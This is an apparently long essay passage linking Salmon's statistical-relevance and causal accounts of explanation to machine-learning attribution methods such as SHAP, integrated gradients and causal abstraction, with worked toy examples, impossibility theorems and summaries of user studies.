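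Salmon's causal account explains an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark from one place to another without further help, as a baseball carries a scuff. A shadow can't, since a change to its shape disappears unless something keeps producing it. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and both come away changed, as in a collision. In the weather example, causal processes link the air pressure to the barometer and to the storm, but none runs from the barometer to the storm.

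### Three causal structures behind one table

Salmon had good reason to want this second stage, because different causes can produce the same probabilities. In the earlier table of a thousand invented days, storms came on 80 per cent of the days with a pressure drop and on 2 per cent of the rest, whether or not the barometer fell. We take the pressure to be a common cause of the barometer reading and the storm because we know how barometers work, but the figures alone don't establish this.

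The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a causal chain leads to the same relevance relations as a common cause. The pressure would still screen off the barometer from the storm if the barometer changed the pressure and the pressure caused the storm, or if the chain ran the other way, from the storm to the pressure to the barometer. All three structures can produce our table exactly, and they differ only in what would happen if someone intervened.

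| Causal structure | Storms if someone forces the barometer down every day | Storms if someone forces the pressure down every day |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure moves the barometer and brings storms | 9.8% | 80% |
| Barometer moves the pressure, which brings storms | 52% | 80% |
| Storms lower the pressure, which moves the barometer | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The 52 per cent in the middle row is the storm rate on days when the barometer fell on its own. If the barometer drives the pressure, forcing it down gives the same storm rate. In the other two structures, forcing it down leaves the storm rate at its overall average.

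If we know that storms come last, we can rule out the third structure, but if the reading and the pressure change together, either could still cause the other. Many data sets don't record the order of events. A table of patients may list blood pressure, weight and diagnosis without showing which changed first.

Screening off can also fail when the causal account is correct. Suppose that the weather service records only whether the pressure dropped, not by how much, and that half of the drops are large. The barometer falls after every large drop and after half of the small ones, and storms follow 90 per cent of large drops and 50 per cent of small ones. Given a recorded drop, the chance of a storm is 70 per cent. If the barometer has also fallen, the drop is more likely to have been large, and the chance rises to 77 per cent. The barometer is therefore still statistically relevant to the storm,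 even though it has no influence on the weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon recognised in later work that a common cause need not screen off its effects.

### A causal version of Salmon's partition

One response is to keep the partition and change the probabilities. Shalizi suggests that two sets of circumstances should share a cell if the event is equally probable when we *set* either of them, instead of when we find either of them:

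$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y \mid do(X = x')).$$

Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt developed the theory of the causal partition in 2015 and 2016. Shalizi reports that it works in almost the same way as Salmon's theory, and that the causal partition is usually coarser than the statistical one, merging some of its cells and splitting none.

In the weather example, suppose we record only the barometer. Storms come on 52 per cent of the days when it falls and 3 per cent of the days when it doesn't, so Salmon's partition has two cells. If pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storms, forcing the barometer up or down doesn't affect storms, so the causal partition has one cell. If the barometer drives the pressure instead, the causal partition keeps both cells. Merging cells removes differences that help us predict the outcome but not control it.

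The word "usually" matters, because two influences can cancel each other out. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of death, from 40 to 20 per cent for severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent for mild ones. Doctors give it to 100 patients, all of them severe, and withhold it from 300 others, of whom 100 are severe. Twenty per cent of each group die, so Salmon's partition by treatment has one cell. But 12.5 per cent would die if the doctors treated all 400 patients, and 25 per cent would die if they treated none, so the causal partition has two cells.

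To draw the causal partition, we need to know what happens when someone sets the variables, which requires an experiment or causal knowledge from elsewhere. The causal partition better describes what an explanation should contain, but it doesn't solve the problem of the three structures.

### Setting a model's inputs

Anyone who can run a model can easily do the experiment by changing one input, holding the others fixed and seeing whether the output changes. The model's output depends only on its complete input, so it is the same whether we find that input in the data or type it in. If the event to be explained is the output, the causal partition of complete inputs is therefore the same as Salmon's, at least for inputs that occur in the data. The two kinds of probability differ only when some of the inputs are unknown, which is where the conditional and marginal value functions give different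 values.

So moving from relevance to causation takes little extra work for the output, though one test of one input shows little. The invented classifier returns "horse" only for pictures with both the outline of a horse and the watermark. Its answer will change if we remove the watermark from a picture that has both, but not if we add the watermark to a picture of an empty field. Both results are correct, but someone who ran only the second test would conclude that the watermark has no effect.

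None of this carries over to the target. The best possible model of storms, given the pressure and the barometer, predicts a storm with probability 0.8 when the pressure has dropped and 0.02 when it hasn't. The model depends only on the table, so it is the same under all three causal structures, as are its inputs and background distribution. Every attribution method must therefore give the same scores in all three cases, even though forcing the barometer down would multiply the number of storms by five in one case and would not change it in the other two.

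This is a stronger limit than the errors with suppressors and watermarks, which arose because the scores failed to track the target and which a better method might avoid. Here the model is as accurate as the data allow, and even faultless scores leave the causal question open. Only more information can narrow it down. Suppose graduate students forced the barometer down on randomly chosen days, and the training data recorded which days. Storms would come on about 52 per cent of those days if the barometer moves the pressure, and on about 10 per cent under either of the other two structures. Telling those two apart would require changing the pressure itself. In either case, the information would come from the experiment, and someone could read it from the data without computing any scores.

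### Three ways to add three numbers

Inside the model, the difficulty is instead that we may know exactly how the output depends on the input and still not know the steps in between. For example, three programs could each take three numbers x, y and z, each 0, 1 or 2, and return their sum. The first adds x and y, then adds z. The second adds y and z, then adds x. The third looks up the sum in a stored table of all 27 possible inputs.

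If all 27 combinations are equally common, the average output is 3. For the input (2, 1, 0), the SHAP scores are 1, 0 and −1, because each number contributes its value minus its average of 1. All three programs get these scores, because the Shapley formula uses only the outputs for different inputs, and the programs' outputs are always the same. Integrated gradients requires slopes, so it can't be applied to a table defined only at whole numbers, but it also gives identical scores to any two models that agree at every point.

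This is the implementation invariance that Sundararajan and colleagues required of a good method. The requirement is sensible for a score that describes how the output depends on the input, but it also means that the score can't be evidence about mechanism, because it would be the same whichever mechanism the model had. Salmon's partition has this property too. For all three of our programs it has the same seven cells, one for each possible sum, and it doesn't show how any of the programs computes the sum.

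Layer-wise relevance propagation isn't invariant in this way, so a difference in its scores could show that two networks work differently. But a score for each input still wouldn't reveal a network's mechanism, such as whether it had added x and y first.

When programs give the same outputs for every input we have tried, the mechanism matters only for inputs we haven't tried. There will always be some, since nobody can try every photograph. Given the input (3, 0, 0), the two programs that add would return 3, while the table has no entry for it. A developer could have predicted this if she knew which program she had, but not from the outputs and scores for the 27 listed inputs alone.

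### Swapping internal values

To tell the programs apart, we have to intervene on the values inside them. A common method is to run the model on two inputs, copy an internal value from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. For example, the first input could be (2, 1, 0), which sums to 3, and the second (0, 0, 2), which sums to 2.

In the first program, the internal value is x + y, which is 3 in the first run and 0 in the second. After the swap, the program adds 0 to the first input's z, which is 0, and returns 0. In the second program, the internal value is y + z, which changes from 1 to 2, and the program returns 4. In the third, the internal value is the table row the program has found. Copying it replaces everything about the first input, so the program returns the sum for the second input, which is 2.

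One result could be a coincidence, and in a real network we wouldn't know in advance what an internal value stands for. Causal abstraction makes the test systematic. We start with a simple causal model of what the network may be doing, such as "it adds x and y, then adds z". We propose which of the network's internal values correspond to each variable in that model. For many pairs of inputs, we make the same swap in the model and the network, and count how often they give the same output. If they always agree, the simple model is an abstraction of the network, because it predicts both the network's ordinary behaviour and the effects of interventions on it.

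Buijsman (2026) writes in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that a tool by Geiger and colleagues uses causal techniques of this kind to explain models' outputs, and that it draws on theoretical work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. For our three programs, there are 27 × 27 = 729 ordered pairs of inputs, and we can work out the agreement for every pair.

| Program | SHAP scores at (2, 1, 0) | Output after the swap | Agreement with "adds x and y first" |
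|---|---|---|---|
| Adds x and y first | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 100% |
| Adds y and z first | 1, 0, −1 | 4 | 23% |
| Looks up the answer | 1, 0, −1 | 2 | 33% |

The attribution scores are the same in every row, but the swaps identify the right program. The table never adds anything, yet it agrees with the hypothesis in a third of cases, because the swap gives the expected sum whenever the two inputs have the same z. So if a network agreed with a proposed mechanism 40 per cent of the time, that would be weak evidence for the mechanism.

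### Limits of internal interventions

The result depends on how we match the network's values to the variables of the simple model. For the lookup program, we copied the whole row. Someone defending the hypothesis that the program adds x and y first could propose a different match. To set x + y to its value in the second run, they could move to the row with the second input's x and y and the first input's z. In our example, that is the row for (0, 0, 0), and the program returns 0, as the hypothesis predicts. With this rule, the lookup table agrees with the hypothesis in all 729 cases.

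Under a similar rule, it would also agree perfectly with "adds y and z first", so a program that adds nothing would count as adding in two different orders. This happens because her rule separates x and y from z, which the program itself never does. Perfect agreement is evidence of mechanism only if the match is too simple to do the computation itself. Researchers often require each variable to correspond to a particular set of units, or to a direction in the space of a layer's values. These limits are reasonable, but they are assumptions about how networks store information. A network that stored the sum in a more complicated way would fail the test even if it did add x and y first.

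Redundancy causes the opposite error. A fourth program computes x + y twice, in separate places, and adds z to the larger of the two results. For (2, 1, 0), both copies hold 3. If we set one copy to 0, the other still holds 3 and the output doesn't change. We might conclude that the copy we changed plays no part, although it would keep the output at 3 if the other copy were set to 0 instead.

Swapping can also create combinations of internal values that no real input produces. If z were always 2 in the data whenever x and y were both 0, our swap would have put the first program in such a state. Defenders of conditional SHAP scores make the same objection to marginal scores, but about inputs rather than internal values. The usual reply in both cases is that we want to know how the model works, which includes how it responds to unusual states. This reply is more convincing for three-number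 addition, where we know the right answer, than for a large network, where an unusual state may trigger behaviour that has nothing to do with the ordinary case.

Despite these problems, internal interventions can reject a proposed mechanism, which attribution scores can't do. Here they rejected two of the three programs. To confirm a mechanism, we need a simple match chosen in advance, a comparison with networks that lack the mechanism (such as randomly weighted ones), and tests on several places in the network at once.

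### Tracing processes and finding the right level

Salmon's second stage would require tracing the processes that lead to the output. As Buijsman quotes them, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher apply this directly to a network that reads mammograms. They describe feeding in the image and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between nodes as causal interactions, and say that together these lead to the output.

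Even as an account of physical events, Salmon's theory has trouble identifying which properties of a process explain an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a billiards example that Christopher Hitchcock uses to make this objection. A cue stick leaves blue chalk on the cue ball, which passes some of it to the eight ball when they collide. The chalk and the momentum travel along the same processes and through the same collision. Only the momentum explains how the eight ball moves, but the idea of a process that carries marks doesn't distinguish it from the chalk. *Discussion: Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995), where the objection appears, concludes that Salmon's network of processes and interactions contains too little to determine what is explanatorily relevant.

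The objection makes the John Jones case a problem again. When he swallows his wife's birth control pills, they dissolve, enter his blood and take part in genuine causal processes, but they are still irrelevant to his not becoming pregnant.

Similarly, in a neural network, a path of multiplications and additions usually leads from every pixel to the output. If we only traced paths, we would have to include the corner of the sky in the explanation along with the horse. To leave out the sky, we need statistical relevance or a test that changes its pixels. The two stages of Salmon's later account therefore depend on each other more than his ranking of them suggests, because statistical relevance can't identify causes, and we can't tell which features of the causes matter by tracing processes alone.

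Tracing also produces too much detail. Woodward objects that nobody explains the pressure of a gas by following its molecules one at a time. Saying only that the gas consists of colliding molecules that somehow produce its behaviour would be no better. Physicists instead make general assumptions about how the molecules' speeds are distributed and derive the gas's behaviour from them. The derivation also shows that a great many other starting arrangements would have led to the same pressure, which tracing the molecules from one arrangement can't show.

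A useful explanation of an image classifier's mechanism is more detailed than "the weights turned the pixels into the label" and less detailed than a printout of every multiplication. Causal abstraction is an attempt to find that level of detail. It keeps only the internal differences that change the output under intervention, and it checks that nothing important was lost. This applies to the model's internal states Salmon's instruction to divide a class only where the division is relevant.

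### Are explanations of models causal?

Woodward's 2003 interventionist account of explanation doesn't require anyone to trace processes. It holds that an explanation states a general relation between variables that is at least roughly true and correctly shows how the outcome would have changed if someone had set one of the variables to a different value. Watson and Floridi adopted this approach for machine learning in 2021, in a formal framework that presents the explanation of single outputs as a game, and Buijsman adopted it in 2022.

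The interventionist view fits the three programs well. "It returns the sum of its inputs" is a general relation that we can use to predict what would happen if we changed x, so it explains an output whichever program produced it. "It adds x and y first" explains more, since it also covers changes to an internal value. Mechanism is then the same kind of explanation with more variables. By this standard, though, the scores 1, 0 and −1 explain an output only if we add that the model is additive, because a list of scores isn't a general relation.

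By 2026 Buijsman had come to doubt that explanations of models are causal at all. A machine-learning model, he argues, is a mathematical object. Developers fit a function to pairs of inputs and target values, and we want to understand that function. Software is also abstract, on the accounts he favours. The same program can run on many machines, and we can say that a particular run went wrong, which would make no sense if the program were nothing more than its runs. Strictly speaking, the causes are in the chip that carries out the calculation, not in the model. Describing the mammogram network as a set of causal processes therefore wrongly attributes the chip's causes to the model.

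Buijsman still keeps most of the interventionist framework. The output still depends on the input, in the sense that a different input could have given a different output. The phrase "if the calculation had come out differently" is harder to make sense of, since 2 + 1 + 0 could only have been 3. For such cases, he borrows a theory on which we judge which impossible worlds are most similar to the actual one. In practice, we can usually just run the model on the other input. If the code has no bugs and the hardware works, the run gives the answer for the abstract function.

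Buijsman's view fits SHAP and integrated gradients better than it fits explanations of mechanism. Both methods give the same scores for every implementation of a function, so they describe the function itself. But a function in the strict sense is only a list of inputs and outputs, so our three programs would be one object with no order of steps to discover. To distinguish them, Buijsman has to treat a model as an algorithm or a specification, as he does when he discusses software and changes to a network's internal parameters. He and the interventionists would then run the same tests on the same values and disagree only about whether to call the results causal.

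The disagreement matters in some cases. If a memory fault made the first program return 5 for (2, 1, 0), no fact about addition would explain the 5, and we would have to look for a cause in the hardware. Mathematical explanations work better for general facts. A classifier that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold can't compute exclusive-or, whatever its weights are. This explains why every such classifier gets at least one of the four cases wrong. Tracing the training of one classifier step by step would not show that the others must fail too. Buijsman argues that explanations that appeal to mathematical constraints also apply to machine learning. Woodward had made a similar point against Salmon using general relativity, which explains a particle's motion by the geometry of space and time, without tracing any causal process.

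Räz takes a third position and calls the explanations he draws from Salmon's model mathematical and "subcausal". They describe the statistical relations that a network learns between its inputs and the target, without implying that these relations are causal. The storm data don't support a stronger claim, because the network's training data are the same under all three causal structures. Salmon in 1984 would have called such relations evidence, but not yet an explanation. That seems right for explaining why storms happen, but the relations in the data are a large part of why a network predicts storms as well as it does. The network would have learned them equally well if storms had moved the barometer.

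## Predicting the model from its attributions

An explanation that leaves out the mechanism can still be useful if it helps us predict. Salmon judged his own account by this standard. He argued that once we know how the reference class is partitioned, the probability in each cell and which cell a member belongs to, we know "what degree of expectation is rational" for that member. He then asked what more anyone could want from an explanation.

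For someone who oversees a model, the reference class is the set of inputs the model will receive, and the event to predict is its output. A loan officer who has seen the scores for one rejected applicant might want to predict the model's output for the next applicant, or for the same applicant with a higher income. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares how well users understand different kinds of explanation, describes two such tasks. In forward simulation, the user estimates the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the user changes a feature to get a different output. Salmon's full partition would make both tasks easy. A list of scores is much shorter, and models that behave differently can share the same list, so it may not be enough for either task.

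### Opposite behaviour behind one score

People often infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, and from a score of zero that small changes to the feature would have no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that neither inference is safe in general for a group of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP. The paper cites a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results.

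Their theorems apply to methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the background. The second is linearity, which means that when the model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Linearity is a property of the method, so the model itself can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

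For a model with one feature, completeness alone determines the score. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, measured in tens of thousands. Half the background applicants have an income of 1, half have 5, and our applicant has 3. Here are four possible models, each linear between the listed points.

| Model | Output at 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 5 | Her income score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
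| Rising near 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Falling near 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat near 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rising throughout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

In the top three rows, the average output over the background is 2 and her output is 3, so her score is 1. But a small raise would help her under one model, hurt her under another and make no difference under the third. The model in the last row behaves exactly like the first for incomes between 2 and 4, but gives her a score of 0.

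We can do this because the score depends on the outputs at 1 and 5, which we can change without changing the model's behaviour near 3. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour of one feature near the input and any score, there is a model with both. Adding features doesn't help, since a linear method gives income the same score in a larger model whose output still depends only on income.

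The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that some of the background lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour being asked about near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this second condition at moderate sizes because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

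Conditional SHAP scores are complete, but they aren't linear in this sense when features are related. In the storm example, the barometer got a nonzero score even though the model didn't use it. The lack of linearity doesn't make conditional scores safe, because they equal marginal scores when there is only one feature, as in the table.

### Which inferences are no better than guessing

Suppose our applicant knows that her model is either the one that rises near 3 or the one that falls, and she must decide which from her score. The score is 1 under both models, so whatever rule she uses, she answers "rising" with the same probability p in either case. She is right with probability p if the model rises and 1 − p if it falls. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin. Knowing her output wouldn't help either, because it is 3 under both models.

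Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds for any pair of behaviours that meet their assumptions. They treat the user's decision as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model. If we take the user's worst chance of being right under each hypothesis, the two can't add up to more than 1. The result covers these questions:

- whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output, which matters to someone seeking a better decision;
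- whether the output responds at all to small changes in a feature, which matters to someone checking for a watermark or another spurious clue;
- which of any two specified ways the output varies with a feature near the input.

The result applies only to attribution methods that are complete and linear, and to a user who has only the scores for one input. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once. As with exclusive-or and the additive model, scores at other inputs would distinguish the models, but only by reproducing their outputs.

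A gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the change we care about is small enough, the gradient always distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to do this even for such small changes, because they still depend on inputs far away.

One could object that a worst case proves little about the models that people really train. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this partly with a calculation over very simple models. Take the model $ax^2 - x$, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a background in which x is −0.8 or 0.8 equally often. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.36a − 1. These have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens 31 per cent of the time. For models of this kind, they put the rate of wrong signs between 25 and 50 per cent. (That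 range holds if the background averages zero, a condition missing from their statement of the result.)

They also ran experiments with networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each feature, they moved its value up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tried to predict these changes from the attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

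I think part of this failure comes from how the test used the scores. It predicted that raising a feature would help if the feature had a high score. That can go wrong even for a linear model. In the earlier lending model, $f = 2a + b$, our applicant's income scored −2 against approved applicants, although every extra unit of income raises her output by 2. Dividing the score by the difference between her income and theirs, which is −1, gives the correct slope.

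This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's lowest value rather than its average. No value is then below the baseline, so in a linear model the sign of a nonzero score matches the sign of the slope. The experiments are still good evidence against a common way of using scores, but they don't show that the scores contained no information about these networks.

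The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because they behave the same way near the input as everywhere else. Predictions about a nearly linear model should also be fairly safe, but only if we know that it is nearly linear. Someone who knows this and the baseline can turn each score into a slope and predict the output for other inputs.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. If our applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, the lender can raise the income on her application and look at the output.

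They work out how many runs a more open question needs. Suppose we want to know whether the output responds to a feature anywhere within a distance δ of its current value, and we care only about changes of at least ε. Suppose also that the output can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the feature. We try n random values in that range and conclude that the model uses the feature if the output ever changes. We will never accuse a model whose output stays constant, and the chance of catching one that does respond is at least

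$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92 per cent chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching a chance above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs.

A narrower question can take much less computation. We need only two runs of the model to find out whether removing the whole watermark would change the output for one photograph. SHAP also runs the model on many altered inputs, so testing the model directly won't necessarily take more computation than calculating the scores.

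Direct testing is also limited, because the applicant usually can't run the lender's model and an auditor has to suspect the watermark before testing it. Scores may still help in choosing which features to test first, as long as nobody skips an important feature because its score is low.

### Experiments with people

The theorems assume a user who has only the scores. Real users also see the input, know something about the subject and learn from earlier cases, so finding out whether attributions help them requires experiments.

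Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people recruited online. Each participant saw a wavy line with a heatmap over it and had to predict whether an AI would label the line A or B. The line contained a peak for class A or a valley for class B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. The heatmap showed where to look but not the class, so participants had to work out the rule. They practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. There was no real AI, so the researchers could control exactly how much of the highlighted area covered the true location.

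| Overlap with the true location | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would get 50 per cent right. Accurate heatmaps led to about three more correct answers out of 20 than poor ones did. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent overlap was inconclusive. With 70 per cent overlap or less, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 right.

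Even with perfect heatmaps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. Only 14 of the 51 people in that group correctly described the pattern the AI used when asked, and some who predicted well described the wrong one. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so someone with a poor heatmap may not realise that it isn't helping.

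The study had no group without heatmaps, so it doesn't measure how much heatmaps help compared with having none. A misplaced heatmap could be worse than none. The task also suited heatmaps unusually well, because people mostly needed to know the location and the rule was the same every time.

An older study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), did include such a comparison. In it, 320 people judged whether an image classifier's label was correct. All of them saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. On ordinary photographs of many kinds of object, people with only the confidence score were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8 per cent. Automatically accepting or rejecting labels by their confidence was 80.8 per cent accurate.

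This benefit may not have come from learning about the classifier. One of the heatmaps came from a separate program that highlights the main object in a picture and ignores the classifier, and people who saw it also did better than those who saw only the confidence score. The heatmaps may only have drawn people's attention to the object they needed to identify.

The benefit disappeared when the task was to identify dog breeds, which most people know less about. On a mixture of ordinary dog photographs and ones altered to fool the classifier, people with one type of attribution map were right 56.7 per cent of the time, against 61.7 per cent for people with only the confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues also tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful, so their results don't show whether those methods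 can help.

Baer and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, since explanations sometimes help people catch an AI's mistakes and sometimes make them rely on it whether or not it is right. In an earlier study by Colin and colleagues, people learned to predict an image classifier from saliency maps. How well they predicted had no clear link to the maps' scores on standard accuracy measures. But the maps from different methods also looked different, so accuracy wasn't the only thing that varied.

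### Predicting a language model's answers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a language model in place of human participants. The judge saw a passage, a question and another model's answer, and had to predict how that model would answer a different question about the same passage. It did this with and without an explanation of the original answer. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions and three small open-weight models. These are the gains in the percentage of answers that the judge predicted exactly:

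| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highest-scoring token (a word or part of one) | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Reason the model gave after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The attributions came from a method that removes or changes parts of the text and measures the effect on the answer. The judge gained a good deal from the top sentence but almost nothing from the top token, so feature size can matter a lot. Having another language model rewrite the attributions in more fluent English gave gains of only about 2 points.

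The judge's predictions can improve without the judge learning anything about the particular model. Hong and Roth gave it one model's written reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised exact predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. Most of the gain apparently came from information about the passage that would help the judge predict any competent model's answers. The same could be true of the highlighted sentences, and swapping them between models would test this. Hong and Roth also leave open how closely a language model's predictions match those people would make from the same explanations.

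### Misreading an accurate score

People can also misread a score they are shown. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people sentences in which a stronger colour meant that a word was more important to the model. The participants rated the importance of one word in each sentence from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so the words themselves should not have affected the 7,500 ratings.

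People gave lower ratings to short words, perhaps because they have a smaller coloured area. They gave higher ratings to strongly emotional words and to words in short sentences. Capital letters and a word's position in the sentence also affected the ratings. Showing the scores as bar charts removed the effect of word length.

These errors are separate from those the theorems describe. A better display of scores can stop people from reading a 0.3 as a 0.5, but it won't show whether raising the feature would raise the output.

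### What to report with a score

To use a score, a reader needs to know which output it explains, which cases the method compares the input with, and how the method removes a feature. The reader also needs the estimation error and the results of any checks. Sarpong and Commey turn these needs into a ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

We can fill it in for our applicant under the linear lending model. Suppose the lender compares her with a sample of 100 approved applicants, who average 4 for income and 4 for years in the job, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively.

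| Item | Entry for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Linear formula 2a + b; its value for her is 11, and approval requires 11.5 |
| Features and display | Income in tens of thousands and years in the job; scores of −2 and 1, with their signs |
| Background | 100 approved applicants, with an average output of 12 |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Sets of features | All four, with no sampling |
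| Axioms | Complete (−2 + 1 = 11 − 12) and linear; an unused feature would score 0 |
| Estimation error | Standard error of 0.2 for each score, from the choice of 100 people |
| Sanity check | Swapping the two weights changes the scores to −1 and 2 |
| Faithfulness and stability | Setting her income to 4 raises the output by 2; a change of 0.1 in her income moves its score by 0.2 |
| Known problems | Income and time in the job may be related; a negative score doesn't mean that more income would hurt |

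The entry for estimation error is easy to get wrong. In one of Sarpong and Commey's own examples, a tree-based model predicts loan defaults, and they report no sampling error because the program computes the scores exactly. But the scores also depend on a background of 1,000 reference cases. If those are a sample from a larger population, a different 1,000 would give slightly different scores.

The faithfulness entry also depends on the measure's assumptions. Infidelity, one measure that Sarpong and Commey recommend, multiplies each score by a change in the feature and compares the result with the actual change in the output. It would treat our applicant's score of −2 as a slope and predict that cutting her income by 1 would raise the output by 2, but the output would fall by 2. A correct SHAP score can therefore do badly on this measure.

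Our applicant can use the completed checklist to predict what the model would do, because the entry for the model gives the formula. She needs another 0.5 points, so an extra 2,500 in income or another six months in her job would be enough. If that entry said only "neural network", she couldn't tell whether a higher income would help, even with the other nine entries complete, unless the lender ran the model again with the higher income.
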